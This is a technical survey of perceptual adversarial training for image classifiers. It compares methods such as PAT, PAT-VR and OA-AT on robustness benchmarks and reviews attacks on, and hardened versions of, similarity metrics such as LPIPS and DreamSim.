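On CIFAR-10, RLAT gained 9.5 points over ordinary training, while well-tuned L2 training gained 8.8. The 0.7-point difference is small but probably real, since RLAT's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over three training runs. PAT did worse than both pixel-based methods, even after Kireev and colleagues tuned its limit for this test. AugMix alone did better than any of the adversarial methods, and adding RLAT improved it further.

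Adversarial training reached 82.7% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ limit of 1 level out of 255, but only 73.8% with the usual limit of 8, slightly below ordinary training. Earlier studies had often tested published classifiers trained with limits suited to deliberate attacks, and many had concluded that adversarial training did not help with corruptions.

The ImageNet-100 result for PAT has the same weakness. To save computation, Kireev and colleagues used a classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Its clean accuracy was about 15 points below that of the others, but it was still more accurate on the most severe corruptions than the classifiers from ordinary, pixel-based and RLAT training. It also scored 34.6% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, compared with 33.2% after ordinary training. A smaller training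 limit might have preserved more of its accuracy on mild corruptions, but Kireev and colleagues did not test this.

The same study provides some support for LPIPS as a measure of image damage. For elastic transformation, a kind of random warping, the average L2 distance from the original fell from 7.37 at the lowest severity to 4.76 at the highest, while LPIPS rose from 0.168 to 0.198, with a slight dip in between. LPIPS also correlated better than L2 with a classifier's error rate for every group of corruptions except noise.

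However, a better measure of damage did not make training much better. The best L2 training limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, while the corrupted images had average L2 distances of 0.43 to 12.95. L2 training still improved accuracy on these images, so training with a distance can help with corruptions far outside the training limit.

### PAT-VR: a penalty on differences between altered copies

PAT punishes only the altered image with the highest loss. Dai et al. (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, added a second penalty for the largest difference between the classifier's responses to any two permitted copies of the same image. They call this difference variation:

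$$V(h,N)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

N(x) is the set of permitted altered copies of the image x, and h(x) is the list of features that the network computes, which in the main experiments are the classifier's raw class scores. If a classifier gives a picture of a dog a "dog" score of 5, and permitted changes can lower that score to 4 or raise it to 7, the variation for that score is 3. A penalty based only on the distance from the original would be 2.

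The combined method, PAT-VR, where VR stands for "variation regularization", minimizes

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\mathcal L(f(x'),y)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in N(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

The first term is the loss from PAT, and N(x) is the set of images within the LPIPS limit. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary PAT. The second term needs a separate search, which slows training, because the two copies that differ most may not include the one with the highest loss.

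Dai et al. derive the penalty from a bound on how much worse a classifier can do against unfamiliar attacks. Let S be the changes used in training and T a larger set that contains S. If the loss can change at most K times as fast as the features, then the highest loss within T exceeds the highest loss within S by at most K times the distance between the features of the two worst images. Both images belong to T, so this distance is no larger than the variation over T:

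$$\text{loss over }T-\text{loss over }S\;\le\;K\cdot V(h,T)$$

Training can reduce only the variation over S, so the argument depends on a rule, which Dai et al. call an expansion function, that limits the variation over T whenever the variation over S is small. Such a rule does not always exist. If S contains only the original image, the variation over S is zero for every classifier, however large the variation over T is.

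Dai et al. proved that a linear rule exists for linear features and unions of two L_p limits. They also measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 classifiers for each of two pixel limits. In every case they could draw a straight line above all the points, with slopes from 1.00 to 16.12. A slope of 16 allows variation over the unfamiliar attacks to be 16 times that over the training attacks, so the guarantee can be very weak. These results concern pixel limits and do not establish a rule linking LPIPS changes to warps or colour changes, so the case for PAT-VR rests on its measured accuracy.

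The table gives those measurements, in percentages, for ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10. Training and both perceptual attacks used LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet, and the attacks had a limit of 0.5. The union covers L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks.

| Attack | Trained at 0.5, λ = 0 | Trained at 0.5, λ = 0.05 | Trained at 0.5, λ = 0.1 | Trained at 1, λ = 0 | Trained at 1, λ = 0.05 | Trained at 1, λ = 0.1 |
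|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 86.6 | 86.9 | 85.1 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| L∞ | 38.8 | 34.9 | 31.4 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| L2 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 35.1 |
| StAdv | 5.8 | 9.4 | 44.9 | 64.5 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| ReColorAdv | 60.8 | 64.6 | 80.5 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| Union | 2.1 | 3.7 | 24.9 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 28.8 |
| PPGD | 16.2 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| LPA | 2.2 | 2.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 18.5 | 30.8 |

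Dai et al. report that PAT-VR improves on PAT by 21% against LPIPS attacks. This means 21 percentage points, as accuracy under LPA rose from 9.8% to 30.8% at a training limit of 1. Union accuracy rose by only one point, from 27.8% to 28.8%. Dai et al. took the figures for PAT at a limit of 1 from Laidlaw and colleagues, so the comparison mixes two sets of experiments.

The results at a limit of 0.5, where all three classifiers come from Dai et al., are more useful for judging the penalty. Setting λ to 0.1 raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and accuracy under both L∞ and L2 attacks by about 7 points. The resulting classifier has nearly the same union accuracy as the original AlexNet version of PAT, and its clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher. It also has higher union and clean accuracy than self-bounded PAT.

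Raising λ from 0 to 0.05 hardly changes accuracy under StAdv or LPA, but raising it to 0.1 adds 35.5 and 27.5 points respectively. λ would therefore be hard to choose without knowing the attacks in advance, since a slightly weaker penalty could lose nearly all the benefit.

The higher accuracy under LPA also needs to be checked with another search method. A flatter classifier gives an attacker smaller gradients, so LPA may miss even more adversarial examples than it did in the tests by Liang and colleagues. PAT-VR's lead could therefore shrink under a stronger attack, although its better results under StAdv and ReColorAdv suggest that the classifier did become less sensitive.

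PAT-VR's penalty does not depend on LPIPS. When Dai et al. added it to L2 training of a ResNet-18, accuracy under the union of L2 and StAdv (spatial warping) attacks rose from 0.76% to 34.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Much of PAT-VR's resistance to warping may therefore come from the penalty rather than from LPIPS.

### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training: LPIPS inside a pixel limit

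Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, used LPIPS for a different purpose. They kept an L∞ limit but raised it on CIFAR-10 from the usual 8/255 to 16/255. At this limit, some altered images still appear to show the same content, while others begin to resemble another class. In one of their examples, a frog partly turns into a deer, but ordinary adversarial training would still teach the classifier to call it a frog. Training on such images hurts clean accuracy, which fell under standard PGD training from 81.1% at 8/255 to 64.9% at 16/255.

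Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) is named after the "oracle", an ideal observer who labels each image as a person would. The limit on how much each pixel may change rises gradually during training. Up to 12 levels, the method treats all changes as leaving the correct label intact and uses standard adversarial training. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of training image.

The first kind should keep its original label. To produce it, the attack maximizes

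$$\mathcal L_{ce}(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\cdot\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\tilde x)$$

within the L∞ limit. The LPIPS penalty steers the search away from changes that make the picture look like something else. Unlike PAT, OA-AT sets no limit on the LPIPS distance, and every image has to stay within the pixel limit.

The second kind of altered picture may no longer show what the original showed. The attack generates it without the LPIPS penalty, and the classifier trains to match a mixture of its predictions for the original and for a copy altered at least as much as this picture. Suppose the classifier gives the original a 90% probability of being a frog and 5% of being a deer, and gives the strongly altered copy 30% and 60%. If the prediction for the original has a weight of 0.7, the training target is 72% frog and 21.5% deer. The classifier may therefore become less certain as the picture becomes ambiguous.

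Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS with an ordinary AlexNet could not distinguish attacked images whose meaning had changed from those whose meaning had not, but LPIPS with an adversarially trained network could. For that network, they used a running average of the classifier's own weights, which they already kept for other reasons. The finding is relevant to the AlexNet version of PAT, whose limit relies on AlexNet to exclude changes that alter an image's meaning. However, it comes from attacks on robust classifiers at large pixel limits, not from images within PAT's LPIPS limits.

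The next table compares OA-AT with AWP, the adversarial training method it builds on. AWP also shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during each training step so that the classifier learns to tolerate such shifts. For the limit of 16, the researchers used Square Attack and RayS, which need no gradients and tend to leave the picture's content intact. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, limit 8 | Square and RayS, limit 16 |
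|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.5 | 49.9 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.2 | 50.9 | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.4 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.3 | 58.0 | 35.3 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | AWP | 82.7 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 83.0 | 59.3 | 48.0 |

OA-AT was more robust at both limits, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The benefit also held on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 7 hours and 16 minutes, compared with 7 hours and 27 minutes for AWP, so adding LPIPS to a pixel-limited attack need not make training slow.

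LPIPS modestly improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but it accounts for only part of the gain. When Addepalli and colleagues removed the LPIPS penalty from the ResNet-18 version, clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.5%, and accuracy under GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack, fell from 51.4% to 50.6% at a limit of 8. At a limit of 16, accuracy under GAMA rose from 22.7% to 24.1%. They attribute the rise to the stronger training attacks, but some of GAMA's images at that limit may also deserve a new label, in which case predicting the original label would be wrong. The wider network showed the same pattern.

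### Wider lists of attacks

Five attacks are a small sample of everything that people might overlook. The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark from Kang and colleagues, uses eight core attacks:

- JPEG changes the image's frequency coefficients.
- Elastic applies a smooth warp.
- Wood overlays a pattern of rings.
- Glitch shifts the colour channels within horizontal bars.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
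- Pixel reduces the resolution in blocks.
- Snow adds snowflakes.
- Gabor covers the image with striped noise.

Several of the eight attacks change images in ways that people can easily see. The attacks therefore test whether a classifier keeps the label a person would give, which is a wider goal than PAT's. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks. A ResNet-50 scored 1.6% after ordinary training, 10.0% after L∞ training and 13.9% after L2 training.

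The benchmark's table of baseline classifiers includes no perceptually trained model. The original PAT classifiers could not be tested directly on the ImageNet version, because they recognize either the ten CIFAR-10 classes or 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A companion benchmark, CIFAR-10-UA, suits them better.

*MultiRobustBench* ranks PAT and PAT-VR on CIFAR-10. Its nine attack types are L1, L2 and L∞ noise, StAdv, ReColorAdv, elastic warping, two JPEG attacks with different limits, and LPIPS attacks. For the LPIPS type, a classifier has to withstand both PPGD and LPA. PAT's training covered about 12% of the benchmark's 180 combinations of attack type and strength.

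The benchmark compares each classifier with specialists, which are ResNet-18s trained on the very attack in question. Its worst-case score is

$$100\times\min_{P}\frac{\text{accuracy under attack }P}{\text{accuracy of the specialist for }P}$$

If a classifier is right on 2% of images under some attack and the specialist is right on 66%, the score is about 3. The average score uses the mean of these ratios instead of the minimum.

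| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Worst-case score | Worst-case rank of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT-VR | 72.5% | 3.30 | 1 |
| PAT | 71.6% | 3.04 | 2 |
| Manifold regularization | 72.1% | 2.47 | 3 |

Although the two PAT classifiers ranked first and second, each had only about 3% of a specialist's accuracy against its worst attack, and their lead over manifold regularization, which uses no perceptual distance, was less than one point. On the average score, PAT came sixth, just below PAT-VR and manifold regularization. The leader, which scored 67.76, was trained on three kinds of pixel noise with extra data. Three of the researchers behind the benchmark, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, had also developed PAT-VR, so its first place is not an independent result.

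PAT had the best average score of all 16 classifiers against StAdv, at 50.35, which means it was about half as accurate as the specialists over 20 attack strengths. At the single strength that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, the AlexNet version of PAT beat a StAdv specialist by 10.6 points. The longer test confirms that PAT resists small warps relatively well, but its lead over specialized training does not last across the full range of strengths.

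Resistance to StAdv did not carry over fully to elastic warping, even though both attacks move pixels. The best average score against elastic attacks was 38.48, from a classifier trained with an L∞ limit. *MultiRobustBench* also includes new PAT training runs, at an LPIPS limit of 0.5, that help explain the low worst-case scores. As training went on, these classifiers improved on average, but their worst-case score fell because of elastic attacks. Their worst-case scores for the other attack types rose.

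### Larger networks, extra data and repeated training

The researchers also used those runs to test whether PAT benefits from larger networks. They trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, and the two smaller networks generally had higher clean accuracy and higher scores. The researchers suggest that large networks adapt too closely to the attacks used in training. The comparison covers one dataset of small images and one family of networks, so it does not rule out gains from larger networks with more data.

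Adding a million synthetic images considerably raised the average score of a PAT-trained ResNet-18, to 69.14, but left its worst-case score about the same. The researchers call the average the best result compared with the models on the leaderboard. However, they used weaker L_p attacks in this experiment to save computation, and they state elsewhere in the paper that its scores are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

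Several groups have retrained PAT, but mostly at smaller limits than the one that gave its best CIFAR-10 result. Dai et al.'s unpenalized run at a limit of 0.5 had 86.6% clean accuracy, close to the 86.0% that Dolatabadi et al. obtained at the same limit. Its union accuracy was 2.1%, below the 4.0% that Laidlaw et al. reported for L2 training. This low figure agrees with the steep drop that Laidlaw et al. saw when they lowered the AlexNet limit from 1 to 0.7, and confirms that PAT's resistance to combined attacks depends on a large limit.

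The support is less direct for the original limit of 1, because Dai et al. reused the published accuracies and the leaderboard in *MultiRobustBench* tests an already trained model. The closest to a repeat is the PAT-VR run with the weaker penalty, λ = 0.05. It had 28.2% union accuracy, compared with 27.8% for the original. The penalty had little effect on union accuracy at this limit, so the match makes it likely that the original result was not a lucky training run.

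*R-LPIPS* reports that, on CIFAR-10, PAT retained some accuracy under PPGD and LPA but was highly vulnerable when the same two attacks used a version of LPIPS hardened against attack. The two distances may have different scales, so the same limit may allow larger changes under one than under the other. Even so, the drop fits the earlier finding that accuracy under a perceptual attack depends strongly on which network measures the distance.

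Pixel-based training may now be able to match PAT's union accuracy on CIFAR-10, given the results Dai and colleagues obtained in 2025 by adding a related penalty to L2 training. A direct comparison would need to apply the penalty to both L2 training and PAT, with the same network, clean accuracy and attacks.

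## Attacks on similarity metrics and what they mean for training, 2023–2026

In perceptual adversarial training (PAT), LPIPS determines which altered images the classifier may train on, so errors in LPIPS become errors in the training set. The 2019 attacks by Kettunen and colleagues exposed such errors, but only in LPIPS and its variants, and on a small number of photographs. Ghildyal and Liu then attacked a wide range of similarity metrics on thousands of images. Later groups attacked DreamSim, a newer metric. DreamSim matches people's choices more often than LPIPS does, but better agreement with people did not make these metrics harder to attack.

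### Reversing a metric's ranking

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, but a similarity metric outputs only a distance, and a 10% rise in one metric's score doesn't mean the same as a 10% rise in another's. Ghildyal and Liu therefore used the forced-choice examples from BAPPS and counted an attack as successful if it reversed the metric's ranking of the two distorted versions of a patch. They kept only the 12,227 of 36,344 examples on which all the participants had agreed, so that each example had a right answer.

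The attack takes the version that the metric ranks closer to the reference and alters it slightly until the metric ranks it farther away. If s_prey is the distance of the version under attack and s_other is the distance of the untouched version, the attack tries to increase

$$J=\left(\frac{s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{other}}+s_{\text{prey}}}-1\right)^2$$

If the distances are 0.1 for the version under attack and 0.4 for the other, the fraction is 0.8 and J is 0.04. As the first distance grows, the fraction falls. When the fraction reaches 0.5, J is 0.25, and any further drop reverses the ranking.

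Ghildyal and Liu used three attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and can change each pixel value by up to about 6 levels out of 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes up to 30 steps and can change each value by up to about 4 levels. The one-pixel attack changes one pixel of the 64×64 patch, chosen by trial and error using only the metric's output.

The table gives each metric's accuracy on the selected examples, followed by the share of its correct rankings that each attack reversed. WaDIQaM-FR is a neural network that rates image quality. DISTS also compares network activations, but uses summary statistics over the whole image instead of differences at each position.

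| Metric | Accuracy before attack | One gradient step | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |

L2 is a useful baseline because a small change can reverse its ranking of two versions only if they were nearly tied. PGD reversed 24% of L2's correct rankings and 78% of those made by LPIPS with AlexNet. The changes that succeeded against LPIPS were also smaller, with an average root-mean-square error of 1.3 levels, compared with 1.9 for L2. Near-ties alone are therefore unlikely to explain the failures of LPIPS.

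DISTS was almost as accurate as LPIPS with AlexNet and much harder to mislead with gradients, but changing one pixel reversed two-thirds of its correct rankings. As with classifiers, resistance to one kind of attack did not carry over to another. The single gradient step reversed more of DISTS's rankings than PGD did only because it was allowed a larger perturbation. With the same limit for both, the single step reversed 16% of the rankings and PGD reversed 21%.

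These rates also depend on the attack's settings. A larger PGD step raised the success rate against LPIPS with AlexNet from 78% to 88% without changing the limit. Ghildyal and Liu did not repeat that test on DISTS, so its 21% rate may overstate its robustness.

### How visible the changes were

No participants judged the attacked images. Ghildyal and Liu instead relied on small pixel errors and their own inspection, and chose the limit of 30 PGD steps after looking at the results. This is reasonable evidence for PGD, which changed the images used to attack LPIPS by an average of little more than one level per value.

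It is weaker for the one-pixel attack. In one published example, the root-mean-square error is only 1.38 across the 12,288 values of a 64×64 colour patch, but all of it comes from one pixel. If the three colour channels change equally, each moves by about 88 levels out of 255, which could be visible against a plain background. The 82% success rate shows that LPIPS reacts strongly to isolated pixels, but some of those reactions may match what people see.

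PGD also worked on larger images. Ghildyal and Liu selected examples from PieAPP, another dataset of human choices, in which more than 85% of people had preferred the same version. On these, PGD reversed 85% of the correct LPIPS rankings at 64×64 pixels and 73% at 256×256. For DISTS, the figures were 12% and 4%. On 768×768 images from a compression competition, PGD reversed nearly all the LPIPS rankings and a third of the DISTS rankings. But it also reversed 80% of the L2 rankings, probably because many of the pairs were close to tied.

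Ghildyal and Liu also altered the version that people found less similar to the reference. In 59.9% of the examples that LPIPS with AlexNet had ranked correctly, this version's distance from the reference fell below the other version's, though not to zero. The pixel changes were again slight, so the original distortion was still visible.

### Attacks that transfer between metrics

The gradient attacks need access to the metric's network. Ghildyal and Liu tested whether metrics share errors by making adversarial images against LPIPS with AlexNet and trying them on other metrics. They started with StAdv, the warping attack, which reversed 4,658 of the 11,303 correct rankings. They discarded images with a root-mean-square error above 3 levels, then any whose changes they could see, which left 2,726.

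They also attacked the unwarped versions of these images with 10 PGD steps, and added 10 or 20 PGD steps to the warped versions. The table shows the share of each metric's correct rankings that the images reversed. ST-LPIPS is the shift-tolerant version of LPIPS that Ghildyal and Liu introduced in 2022, and PIM is a metric trained on neighbouring video frames without human judgements.

| Metric | StAdv | PGD, 10 steps | StAdv and 10 PGD steps | StAdv and 20 PGD steps |
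|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaDIQaM-FR | 3% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| L2 | 4% | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| ST-LPIPS, AlexNet | 4% | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| SSIM | 4% | 11% | 16% | 26% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 6% | 19% | 28% | 43% |
| DISTS | 6% | 13% | 21% | 33% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| PIM-5 | 31% | 31% | 35% | 39% |

Combining warps with pixel changes misled every metric in the table more often than either did alone. The StAdv warps alone rarely misled LPIPS with VGG, although they had misled LPIPS with AlexNet on every image in the set, so many of the errors are specific to one network. PIM was the most vulnerable of these metrics to the warps, even though it had been robust to small shifts in earlier tests.

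A metric with a low transfer rate can still be easy to attack directly. WaDIQaM-FR had the lowest rate in three of the table's four columns, but PGD attacks using the metric's own gradients reversed nearly all of its correct rankings. L2's rates are low partly because Ghildyal and Liu had removed the images with the largest pixel errors.

### DreamSim

DreamSim (2023) compares whole images instead of activations at matching positions. It combines the outputs of three large vision networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, into a list of numbers for each image, then measures the angle between the two lists. Its developers tuned it on NIGHTS, a dataset of human similarity judgments on synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, perspective and the number of objects. It matched human judgments on 96.2% of the NIGHTS test examples.

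In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered the reference image but not the two versions being compared with it. DreamSim's agreement with people fell to 46.3% with an L2 limit of 0.5, 16.7% with a limit of 1 and 0.9% with a limit of 2. On a 224×224 colour image, an L2 change of 0.5 averages about a third of a level per colour channel of each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, and a change of 2 averages 1.3 levels.

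At the limit of 0.5, DreamSim's combination of three networks kept much less agreement than two of them did alone. DINO kept 81.9% and OpenCLIP kept 72.3%. Only CLIP did worse than the combination, at 29.9%. An attacker doesn't need to mislead all three networks if a large change in one is enough to move the combined distance.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also altered images to maximize their DreamSim distance from the originals. For 500 ImageNet photographs and an L2 limit of 1, the average distance rose from 0 to about 0.6. In their published examples, pairs of images at similar distances show different subjects, while the attacked copies look the same as the originals.

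*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the weakness in its own tests. At an L2 limit of 3, DreamSim's agreement on NIGHTS was 0.9%, the same as in the earlier study. With changes of up to 4 levels per value, agreement was 0.5% on NIGHTS and zero on BAPPS.

Attacks also made different pictures look similar to DreamSim in a test of a filter for sexual images, which gives each picture the class of its nearest neighbour in a pool of 1,500 labelled images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels and knew the network but not the pool, so the attack moved the picture's representation towards those of 16 other images from the target class. Accuracy on unsafe pictures fell from 95.6% to 5.4%, and DreamSim matched 84% of them to a safe image. The filter only compares distances, so this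 result does not show that they became small enough to fall below a fixed threshold.

### Excesses and gaps in the training set

A perfect threat model for PAT would contain exactly the changes that people cannot see. An LPIPS limit can wrongly include visible changes to which LPIPS assigns a small distance, and wrongly exclude invisible changes to which it assigns a large one.

An excess can do harm out of proportion to its size, because adversarial training looks for the single permitted image with the highest loss. Suppose that the limit around a photograph of a dog permits these images:

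- one with invisible noise, at a loss of 1.2
- one with an obvious colour shift, at a loss of 2.0
- one that now shows a wolf, at a loss of 4.0

A perfect search returns the wolf image, and the training step teaches the classifier to label it a dog. If the training data also contain a similar picture of a real wolf, two nearly identical images have different labels. No classifier can fit both, so accuracy on ordinary dogs and wolves is likely to suffer.

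The colour shift is less of a problem. A person would still see a dog, so the label is right, and the classifier has to resist more than the perceptual threat model requires. This may reduce clean accuracy, but it can also help. Laidlaw and colleagues found that training on warps and colour changes at double strength improved accuracy at the original strength. Their participants noticed the changes in about a quarter of LPA images at a limit of 0.5, so PAT's permitted set contains visible changes, but nobody has counted how many of these would change a person's answer.

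A gap means that the training loss doesn't penalize the classifier for being fooled by certain invisible changes. The classifier may still resist them, since it learns from similar images inside the limit. But an attacker can search the gap, and a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the classifier will resist the changes found there.

If LPIPS assigns a visible change a smaller distance than an invisible one, no limit can exclude the visible change and still admit the invisible one. For example, if the invisible change has a distance of 0.6 and the visible one has a distance of 0.4, any limit that admits the first also admits the second. The reversed rankings in BAPPS are errors of this kind, but most of those comparisons are between two visible distortions, while PAT has to separate visible changes from invisible ones.

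The reversals also say little about how large the gaps are. The square root of LPIPS behaves like an ordinary distance, so a short calculation gives the smallest change that could reverse a ranking. In the examples that LPIPS with AlexNet ranked correctly, the two distances differed by 0.169 on average. If they are 0.10 and 0.27, the attack has to move the image by at least

$$\sqrt{0.27}-\sqrt{0.10}\approx 0.20$$

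on the square-root scale. Laidlaw and colleagues used limits of 0.25 to 1 on that scale, with equal instead of learned weights. The weights make the numbers only roughly comparable, but a change that reverses a ranking could evidently still fall inside PAT's limit. The better evidence for gaps comes from searches that began with a clean image and found a nearby copy at a large LPIPS distance, as Kettunen and colleagues did within an L2 limit.

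PAT's own search is more likely than a randomly chosen attack to find images that are within the LPIPS limit but look changed to people. When an image exceeds the limit, the penalty in Fast-LPA pushes hardest against the changes that add most to LPIPS. Changes that barely affect LPIPS can remain, whether or not people would notice them. The resulting images appear in the training batches, where researchers can inspect them. Images that look unchanged to people but exceed the LPIPS limit never appear there, so researchers have to search for them separately.

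The two versions of PAT should also have errors in different places. The errors stay in the same place during training in the AlexNet version but can shift with every weight update in the self-bounded version. StAdv images that misled AlexNet rarely misled VGG, so an attack on one distance may reveal little about the errors in another.

### Why the measured gains survive

PAT can be useful with an imperfect metric if its training images teach the classifier something that applies to other images. Similarly, L∞ distance is a poor model of vision, but standard adversarial training with it still protects classifiers against small pixel changes.

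The main tests of PAT did not use LPIPS to limit the attacks. On ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT had more than twice the union accuracy of L2 training, and that lead would hold even if LPIPS misjudged every image. On CIFAR-10, the average test attack exceeded the training limit, so the benefit there cannot have depended on the limit covering every test image.

Flaws in LPIPS weaken the claim that a limit on LPIPS distance can stand in for the set of all changes people overlook. They also make accuracy under LPA hard to interpret. PAT classifiers get very few images right under LPA, but some of their errors are on images with visible changes. Their accuracy on invisible changes could be higher than their accuracy under LPA, because the attack also searches visible changes within the limit, or lower, because it leaves out invisible changes outside the limit.

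Tests with L∞ attacks partly check for the gaps, since they include small pixel changes whatever their LPIPS distance. PAT was less accurate than L∞ training under these attacks on both datasets. This may be partly because of the gaps and partly because the same network also had to resist many other kinds of change. Sorting the successful L∞ attacks by LPIPS distance would help separate these explanations. If the gaps are the main cause, PAT's errors should be concentrated at LPIPS distances beyond its training limit.

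Ghildyal and Liu suggest that more accurate and robust metrics could lead to stronger defences. This is plausible because such a metric should leave smaller gaps and allow fewer visible changes, but they did not train a classifier to test it. Details of the search can also matter a great deal. Adding a projection step to Fast-LPA removed most of self-bounded PAT's union accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the metric stayed the same. A fair test of a new metric would therefore need to keep the search the same and compare classifiers with similar clean accuracy.

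### Perceptual distances in papers from 2026

Researchers still use LPIPS to describe how visible an attack is, but recent papers often report it alongside other measures. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nine measures in its study of transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on one classifier and uses against others. Six, including LPIPS and DISTS, compare an altered image with its original. Two, NIQE and CLIP-IQA, rate the altered image alone. The ninth, FID, compares the full set of altered images with the set of clean ones.

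Their results illustrate why one number is not enough. Two of the attacks they tested, MI-FGSM and OPS, had almost the same LPIPS distance at a pixel limit of 16 levels.

| Measure | Better if | MI-FGSM | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | lower | 0.289 | 0.293 |
| DISTS | lower | 0.215 | 0.276 |
| NIQE | lower | 13.08 | 6.75 |
| FID | lower | 59.85 | 143.21 |

MI-FGSM scores better on DISTS and FID, while OPS scores much better on NIQE. None of these metrics can show which images people would find more suspicious. The comparison also doesn't account for success rates, which were 96.1% for OPS and only 42.9% for MI-FGSM. Dai, Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should compare visibility at equal success rates, because an attack can look clean simply by being too weak to succeed often.

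Their own method, which penalizes the largest pixel change, lowered LPIPS by 17% on average across seven attacks. They set the penalty's strength for each attack using quality scores on the same 1,000 images they used for the comparison, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new images. They say that no combination of these measures matches human perception perfectly, and name studies with participants as the next step.

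*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, from October 2026, examines attacks with a limit on the total change and adds a cap on the change to any one value. On ordinary classifiers, attacks with a cap of 32 levels or less kept a median of 97% of their success. Some of the capped attacks on ImageNet also had lower LPIPS and DISTS distances. The paper treats this as evidence of "lower measured perceptual distortion", and explicitly not as evidence that people can't see the changes. It selects each cap by attack success alone, before measuring LPIPS or DISTS, so the attack isn't tuned to the metrics.

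*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports ten measures and describes LPIPS, DISTS and a related metric as following human judgements of similarity. It points out that comparison with an original makes little sense for NatADiff, one of the attacks it tests, because NatADiff generates a new picture from a class label instead of editing a photograph. A high LPIPS distance then means only that two pictures of the same class differ, and the new picture may still look natural.

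Reporting several metrics helps most when their errors are independent. The transfer tests suggest that they are only partly independent, since warping combined with 20 PGD steps against AlexNet also reversed a third of the correct DISTS rankings. An attacker could also include every reported metric in the search. Asking people to judge similarity avoids this problem, and the Mechanical Turk study by Laidlaw and colleagues shows that this is practical for evaluation, if not for training.

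## Metrics built to resist attack, 2023–2026

E-LPIPS made LPIPS harder to attack by averaging over random transformations. From 2023, researchers instead trained metrics against attacks or built them so that a small change to an image provably cannot change the distance much. A metric with fewer errors should also give perceptual adversarial training (PAT) a better set of training images. The new metrics resist noise better than LPIPS or DreamSim, but researchers measured this resistance under L2 and L∞ limits, which use the pixel distances that LPIPS was meant to replace.

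### R-LPIPS: adversarial training on human judgements

R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to the metric instead of a classifier. Like LPIPS, it learns its channel weights w from people's choices in BAPPS, but an attacker first adds a small change δ to one of the two altered copies, x₀ and x₁, of the reference patch x:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\ell_{ce}\Big(g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\Big)$$

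Here h records which copy people chose, g_θ is the small network that predicts this choice from the two distances, and ℓ_ce is the cross-entropy loss. The formula assumes that people would make the same choice with or without δ.

Training changes only the channel weights and leaves the AlexNet that produces the activations fixed. R-LPIPS can therefore give less weight to channels that react strongly to noise, but it cannot learn new channels. The table shows the average of the forced-choice (2AFC) scores that *R-LPIPS* reports for the six BAPPS test sets, with the attack applied to one of the two altered copies.

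| Metric | No attack | L∞ attack, limit 8/255 | L2 attack, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| R-LPIPS, trained against L∞ attacks | 69.2% | 62.4% | 67.0% |
| R-LPIPS, trained against L2 attacks | 69.8% | 61.3% | 67.3% |

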